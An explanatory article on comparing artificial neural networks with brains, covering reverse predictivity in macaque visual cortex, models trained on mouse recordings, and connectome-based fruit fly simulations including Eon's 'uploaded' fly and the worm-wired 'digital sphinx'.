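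Muzellec and Kar ran the test in this direction in *Reverse Predictivity* (2025), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the team used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025), an earlier conference abstract on the project, describes recordings from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques.

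Networks that explained about half of the variation in the neurons' activity often contained units that the neurons could not predict. When Kostousov and colleagues repeated the comparison on one network with different recordings, the neurons explained an average of only 12% of the variation in the network's units.

The asymmetry is not simply a result of recording from few neurons, although a few hundred recording sites cover only a tiny part of the cortex and might be expected to give poor results. Muzellec and Kar checked this by predicting each monkey's neurons from the other's, and the predictions worked about equally well in both directions.

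The test doesn't show that the brain lacks the information in the unpredictable units. A network layer may keep texture or background details that a monkey's brain represents in earlier visual areas, where the team did not record. The inferior temporal cortex may also contain the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. Muzellec's statement that the models rely on components the brain "does not appear to use" therefore goes further than the test alone can support.

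Behavioural results strengthen the evidence for the mismatch. In the conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar compared the tenth of units that matched the neurons best with the tenth that matched them worst. In several kinds of network, including a transformer, the best-matched units better predicted which objects people and monkeys would find hard to tell apart. This suggests that the units without a match in the recordings also contribute less to making the network behave like a primate.

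In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault offers an explanation. Networks may learn many features that help to classify their training pictures but fail under small changes, while brains keep fewer, more robust ones. This idea fits Muzellec and Kar's finding that neural activity better predicts the activity of networks trained to resist misleading pictures.

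Training can reduce the asymmetry. Kostousov and colleagues added a term to the loss that concentrated a layer's activity into fewer independent patterns, without using any brain data. In the most strongly changed networks, the share of the units' variation that the neurons explained rose from 12% to 29%. The researchers describe the loss in the usual direction as modest, but it seems to have been considerable. They combine the forward score $F$ and the reverse score $R$ into

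$$\frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

which rose from about 20% to 31%. If $R$ is 29% and the combined score is 31%, $F$ must be about 33%. The same calculation for the original network gives about 60%, though rounding makes that figure rough.

A high reverse score also doesn't show by itself that a network computes as the brain does. If every unit in a network just measured the brightness of the picture, neural activity could probably predict all of them, but the network would explain almost nothing about how monkeys recognise objects. Kostousov and colleagues found that the reverse score kept rising even after the layer's activity had become more concentrated than earlier studies had measured in the visual cortex. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from making the network simpler rather than more like a brain.

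### Are networks and brains converging?

If all capable visual systems develop the same internal features, networks should become better models of the brain as they improve, even if no one designs them to be. This idea is part of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same description of the world.

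Mineault reports that vision networks still account for only about half of the variation in the activity of high-level visual neurons, as they did ten years ago. Among networks that name more than about 70% of test photographs correctly, the more accurate ones tend to predict the neurons less well. With more training data, networks' behaviour continues to get closer to people's, but the match to neurons levels off. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains are not converging, although we should expect some similarity by default.

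*The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex represents an object's position in a way that matches perception, while current networks do not. Most recordings come from monkeys that are just looking at pictures, which also complicates the comparison. *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT* compared 38 networks with neurons recorded during passive viewing and during an object-recognition task. The match was worse during the task, although the researchers had expected it to be closer because the networks were trained to recognise objects.

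Monkeys' brains differ, so even a perfect model of one would not perfectly predict another, and it is unclear what score a network should have to reach. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should pass if its behaviour and internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than individual animals differ from one another. By this standard, a score of 50% would be a success if other monkeys' neurons also scored 50%, but a serious failure if they scored 80%.

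Comparisons between animals can also help researchers choose the map. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) identifies the kind of map that links one animal's neurons to another's, then uses the same kind to link networks to animals. A test with such a map can give good predictions and still distinguish between mechanisms. The results favoured networks whose units are arranged on a sheet with similar units close together, as in the cortex. The standard test may therefore be weak because of how researchers choose the map, and prediction may be a sounder method than the results for the nine networks suggest.

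### Networks trained on brain recordings

Researchers trained all these networks on pictures or text, then compared them with a brain. They can also train a network directly on recordings of the brain, to predict the neurons' responses.

Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published the best-known example in *Nature* in 2025. They recorded from tens of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice while the mice watched natural films. They then trained one network to predict the neurons' responses from the film and from the mouse's gaze direction, running and pupil size. Most of the network was shared between mice, and each neuron had its own small set of weights for reading out its response. To model a new mouse, the team kept the shared part and fitted the rest to a fairly short recording.

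The network also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it wasn't trained on, such as drifting dots and visual noise. Ren and Bashivan's maps largely failed this test. The two studies differ in species, brain area, amount of data and whether the network itself was trained on neural recordings, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

This is the strongest evidence so far for the claim about outputs. The universal approximation theorem shows only that a suitable network exists. Here, gradient descent found a network of practical size that approximates how thousands of real neurons respond, and the approximation also held for kinds of input the network hadn't learned from. However, the network learned from labels giving each neuron's recorded response. These labels are unusually informative, and no animal has them when it learns to see, so the result doesn't show that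 a network would learn the same responses from an animal's own experience.

Other work shows how useful such predictions can be. Bauer, Margrie and Clopath (2026) reconstructed the films that mice had watched from the activity of their visual cortex, in fine spatial and temporal detail (*Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity*). The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University, Neuralink and others released or began building large models of human or mouse brain activity in 2026. Several teams are betting tens of millions of dollars that the models will keep improving with more data, as language models have. Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will also explain how the brain works, and whether an explanation would have to include the body.

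A large model that predicts the brain well can be almost as hard to understand as the brain. Shrinking the model can help. Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain* describes a network that researchers trained on the responses of macaque neurons and then shrank to a thousandth of its original size. The small version predicted the neurons' responses better than large image-recognition networks did, and it was simple enough for the researchers to work out what some of the neurons respond to. One group detects dots. The small network provides a specific hypothesis about how the cortex might detect them, but other circuits could detect dots too.

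It is less clear whether Wang and colleagues' network computes as the brain does. It had to match only the responses of the recorded neurons, so its inner layers did not have to copy the retina or the other stages between the eye and the cortex. The features it learned for each neuron did help to predict the neuron's anatomical type and some of its connections, so they contain some information about the real circuit. But the modelled neurons do not influence one another, because the network computes each one's response directly from its shared part. Deleting one would not change the others' responses, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can change the activity of the cells it connects to. Kar and DiCarlo list direct interference with neurons among the future tests for models of vision. A network that correctly predicted the effects of silencing particular cells would give much better evidence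 of a shared mechanism than one that predicts only responses to pictures.

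## Does copying a brain's wiring determine what it computes?

Some researchers base artificial networks on a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, instead of fitting the networks to recordings. According to The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and J. Anthony Movshon debated the value of such maps in 2012. Seung argued that the maps could explain perception and memory, and Movshon replied that the link between structure and function is not so simple. Simulations of flies have since shown that wiring does a lot to determine what some circuits do. But the same wiring can carry out many different computations, depending on properties that a connectome leaves out.

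### What a connectome records

To make a connectome, researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first complete map of a fly's brain, the corrections took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The result is a table $A$, in which $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, but a simulation needs much more than these counts.

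| What a simulation needs | What the map supplies |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect | A direct record, with some errors |
| How strong each connection is | The number of synapses, which is a rough guide |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | A prediction from the microscope images |
| How quickly each synapse acts | Nothing |
| Each neuron's threshold and ion channels | Nothing |
| The effects of neuromodulators | Nothing |
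| How synapses change with experience | Nothing |

Researchers have had the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s. *Light, heat, action* explains that the wiring alone still does not account for the worm's behaviour, because internal states and experience alter how well the connections work. Wiring maps are also inexact. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports that differences introduced by the mapping process can be as large as those between individual flies, and that they break trained models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading.

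### A fly's brain made of simple neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much the wiring can predict with very little added to it. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain and gave them all the same properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. When neuron $j$ fires, it changes the input to neuron $i$ by

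$$\Delta g_i=\pm\,0.275\ \text{mV}\times A_{ij}$$

with a plus sign if neuron $j$ excites its targets and a minus sign if it inhibits them. The input fades within milliseconds and the voltage follows it slowly, so the voltage changes by at most about 16% of this amount. A neuron with ten synapses onto its target therefore raises the target's voltage by only 0.43 millivolts. Starting from rest, it would take 17 such neurons firing together to make the target fire. The 0.275 millivolts, which is the same for every synapse in the brain, is the only number the team adjusted. The others came from earlier studies.

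The researchers made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire and watched MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in one run in 100.

The researchers then tested the model's predictions on living flies, using light to switch neurons on. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction would suppress feeding, and switching them on did suppress it. Of 106 types of neuron in the brain's feeding area, the model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of them did, along with four that the model had not predicted.

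The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that the team could test. Many of these were easy, because always predicting "no effect" on the proboscis would have been right for 92 of the 106 types. Without the tests of those 106 types, the model's accuracy was 84%.

Several of the model's mistakes seem to come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent unless something drives them, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect when there is no activity to inhibit. The model therefore missed the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which probably works by silencing another inhibitory neuron. It also wrongly predicted the effect of another neuron, Usnea, which seems to act through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model does not include.

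### Eon's "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" using only the wiring, the signs of the connections and simple model neurons. The same percentage appears in Shiu and colleagues' study, where it mostly measures how often the model correctly predicted whether switching on a neuron extends the proboscis, not how closely a virtual fly behaves like a real one.

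Two days later the company published a more modest technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world, such as contact with sugar or dust, activate the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model.
2. The model calculates which other neurons fire.
3. The program reads a handful of descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. A real fly has more than 1,000 of them.
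4. Separate controllers, which had already learned to imitate the walking of real flies, turn these commands into leg movements.

The simulated brain can therefore influence when the fly turns or grooms, but the trained controllers produce the movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each command affects the body. It also added a model of the visual system, but called it "decorative" because it hardly affects the fly's behaviour. Eon Systems warned against treating the demonstration as proof that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour.

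Srinivas Turaga, who studies fly connectomes at the Janelia research campus, told The Transmitter that any random network might produce a walking fly if attached to the body this way (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*). Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to check. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, agreed that the result is not a full copy of a fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* also raises the question of how the model could control a body when it seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

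### Flies that play video games

Newer maps include that part, the ventral nerve cord. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes a single wiring diagram of the brain, optic lobes and nerve cord, from a study published in *Cell* the same year. According to HotHardware's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, the map has about 166,700 neurons, and programmers connected it to video games within days of its release in September. In one project, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulates sensory neurons, and the network's activity works the controls. Damage to the player stimulates two dopamine neurons as a teaching signal. In another project, Super Mario repeatedly runs into walls.

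Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most lack a full loop from sensing to action. In a full loop, what the fly senses changes its neural activity, which changes what it does, which in turn changes what it senses next. One project played Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time with music. Its developer said that the system worked only on the one track it had learned and made little use of the visual input. Other projects train a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into actions, or use backpropagation to adjust the connections. Mineault writes that in such cases "the connectome is beside the point".

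### The digital sphinx

A team at the University of Washington demonstrated the problem by using the wrong animal's wiring. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, which *eLife* published in August, gave a virtual fly the nervous system of a worm. Their system works as follows:

1. The fly's body produces 148 signals about the angles of its legs and body and how fast they are changing.
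2. Random weights mix these signals and pass them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of what those neurons sense in a real worm.
3. Activity spreads through the worm's 302 simulated neurons. The strengths of their connections come from the number of synapses and never change.
4. An artificial network, the decoder, reads the activity of the worm's 140 motor neurons and sets the forces at 42 points on the fly's legs.

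The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to make the legs follow the recorded movements of real flies. The virtual fly then walked realistically, with natural joint angles and well-coordinated legs. But worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than a worm has in its whole body. Brunton and colleagues call the model biologically meaningless.

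The universal approximation theorem helps explain why it worked. Suppose a joint is at angle $a$ and needs a force of $4a$. If the wiring turns the angle into an activity of $h=2a$, the decoder can produce the right force by computing $2h$. If different wiring produces $h=1-a$, the decoder can compute $4(1-h)$ instead, and the leg moves the same way.

More generally, let $s$ be the state of the body, $h(s)$ the activity that the wiring produces, and $\pi(s)$ the right set of forces. The decoder has to compute a function $D$ for which

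$$D(h(s))=\pi(s)$$

Such a function exists as long as two states that need different forces never produce the same activity. If $h$ and $\pi$ are continuous and the states fill a closed, bounded region, then $D$ is continuous too, and some decoder network can approximate it. In this case, training found a decoder that worked. The wiring only has to preserve the necessary information. Passing 148 signals through 82 neurons could lose some of it, but a walking fly repeats nearly the same cycle of movements, so a few numbers can describe its position in the cycle.

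Brunton and colleagues think that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well, but they did not test one. In comments published with *The digital sphinx*, *eLife*'s reviewers asked for this comparison. They also pointed out that a worm wriggles rhythmically, so the decoder may have used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. A task such as navigating by sight might be much harder to build on a worm's wiring. These are good reasons not to assume that any wiring can produce any behaviour, but realistic walking is still no evidence that a model has the right wiring.

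Copying a brain's wiring may make learning easier, even when a network can be trained to do the same task without it. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a controller with a fly's wiring needed fewer training samples to learn to move a virtual fly than networks with other wiring did.

### Navigation without a trained decoder

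One reviewer asked how anyone could recognise a meaningless model whose parts were less obviously mismatched. One check is to shuffle the wiring and see whether the behaviour survives. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues did this in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), using a map of 172,433 neurons from a female fly. They kept the settings from Shiu and colleagues' model and linked the network to a virtual body with fixed, hand-written rules, so the link could not learn. The virtual flies had to find 32 sources of odour in nine arenas with walls.

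| Network | Average number of sources found |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 (95%) |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 (18%) |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for learning about odours | 3.5 (11%) |
| No network, only a random walk | 2.2 (7%) |

The shuffling kept the number and sign of each neuron's connections, so the success depended on which neurons connect to which. But the wiring contributed less to the steering than the table suggests. A hand-written rule calculates the turn by comparing the odour on the fly's left and right. The network supplies a single number that determines whether the fly turns towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. In a simpler arena with three sources, flies without a mushroom body found none, but they found all three when the researchers replaced the network's number with a constant.

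Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose effects biologists already know, and seven met the team's preset standards. Some failures show the effect of missing information. The giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump, excites a leg motor neuron partly through electrical synapses, which the map does not record. The simulated signal stopped there until the team added a connection by hand. Another neuron, DNa02, makes a walking fly turn by weakening the drive to the legs on one side. The simulated network was silent, so DNa02 had no activity to weaken, and it turned the virtual fly the wrong way.

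### One wiring diagram, many computations

Suppose an input $x$ passes through two neurons in a row, and each multiplies what it receives by its own gain. A connectome shows how the neurons are connected but not their gains. If the task is to output $6x$, the gains could be 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or any other pair whose product is 6. The first neuron's activity would be $2x$ with the first pair and $x$ with the second, so the wiring and the task together do not determine the activity. This problem is called underdetermination. Recording from the first neuron solves it, because if its activity is $2x$, the second gain must be 3.

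Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the same problem in large recurrent networks. They gave a "student" network the same connections as a "teacher" but different properties for its individual neurons, and trained only those properties. The student could learn to produce the teacher's output while its internal activity remained quite different. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes the general result that one wiring diagram allows many kinds of activity, but recordings from a small share of the neurons can be enough to identify the right one. A few recordings can be enough because connected neurons influence one another, so the activity of one carries information about the properties of others.

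The difference can also matter for behaviour. Minnick and colleagues' original network responded to odours far more widely than a real fly's brain does, so they made a second version with one class of synapse in the smell pathway reduced to 15% of its original strength. They then trained both versions to avoid an odour, using a simulated punishment that weakened the output synapses of recently active Kenyon cells, which are neurons in the mushroom body.

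| | Original strengths | One class of synapse at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyon cells active without an odour | 69% | 12% |
| Flies that reached the odour before training | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| After punishment with the odour | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| After punishment without the odour | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Both versions approached the odour before training and learned to avoid it when it came with punishment. They differed only in the last test. In the original version most Kenyon cells fired all the time, so punishment weakened their synapses with or without an odour. The second version learned to connect the punishment with the odour, as a real fly does. The two have identical wiring, and an experimenter who ran only the first two tests would have thought they computed the same thing.

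Training on the right task can narrow the possibilities. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built a network from 64 types of visual neuron, connected as they are in a fly. Cells of the same type shared the same properties, which left only 735 unknown numbers (Machine Learning for Science, 2024). The team set these numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos, without recordings of neurons, yet the network's activity matched many earlier measurements from real flies. Networks with different starting values still learned to detect motion in different ways, and the known responses of some cells helped to show which networks resembled the fly.

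This method relies on knowing what a circuit is for. Detecting motion is a plausible task for part of a fly's visual system, but nobody can write down a task for a whole brain. A network with the same wiring can also be trained to do things that no fly does. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) describes a network that has a fly's wiring and learned tasks devised by people.

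### The shortage of data

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could be a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would use the person's actual memory or report that there was none.

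A single graphics processor can run a simplified model of an insect's whole nervous system, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle to simulating the brains of small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental limit. Microscopes can now follow the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but too slowly to detect every spike. No method has recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

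Researchers also rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, because they have to record its activity while it is alive and map its brain after it dies. Even with both, several settings of a model may fit passive recordings equally well. To tell these settings apart, researchers need to switch particular neurons on or off and measure how the others respond.

Mapping a brain's wiring has become cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than those of a fish larva. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of large brains to become feasible long before anyone can record from all their cells. They recommend starting with worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, and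 collecting the wiring, activity and molecular details from the same animals. Researchers could then remove details from a working model one at a time to learn which ones a faithful copy needs.
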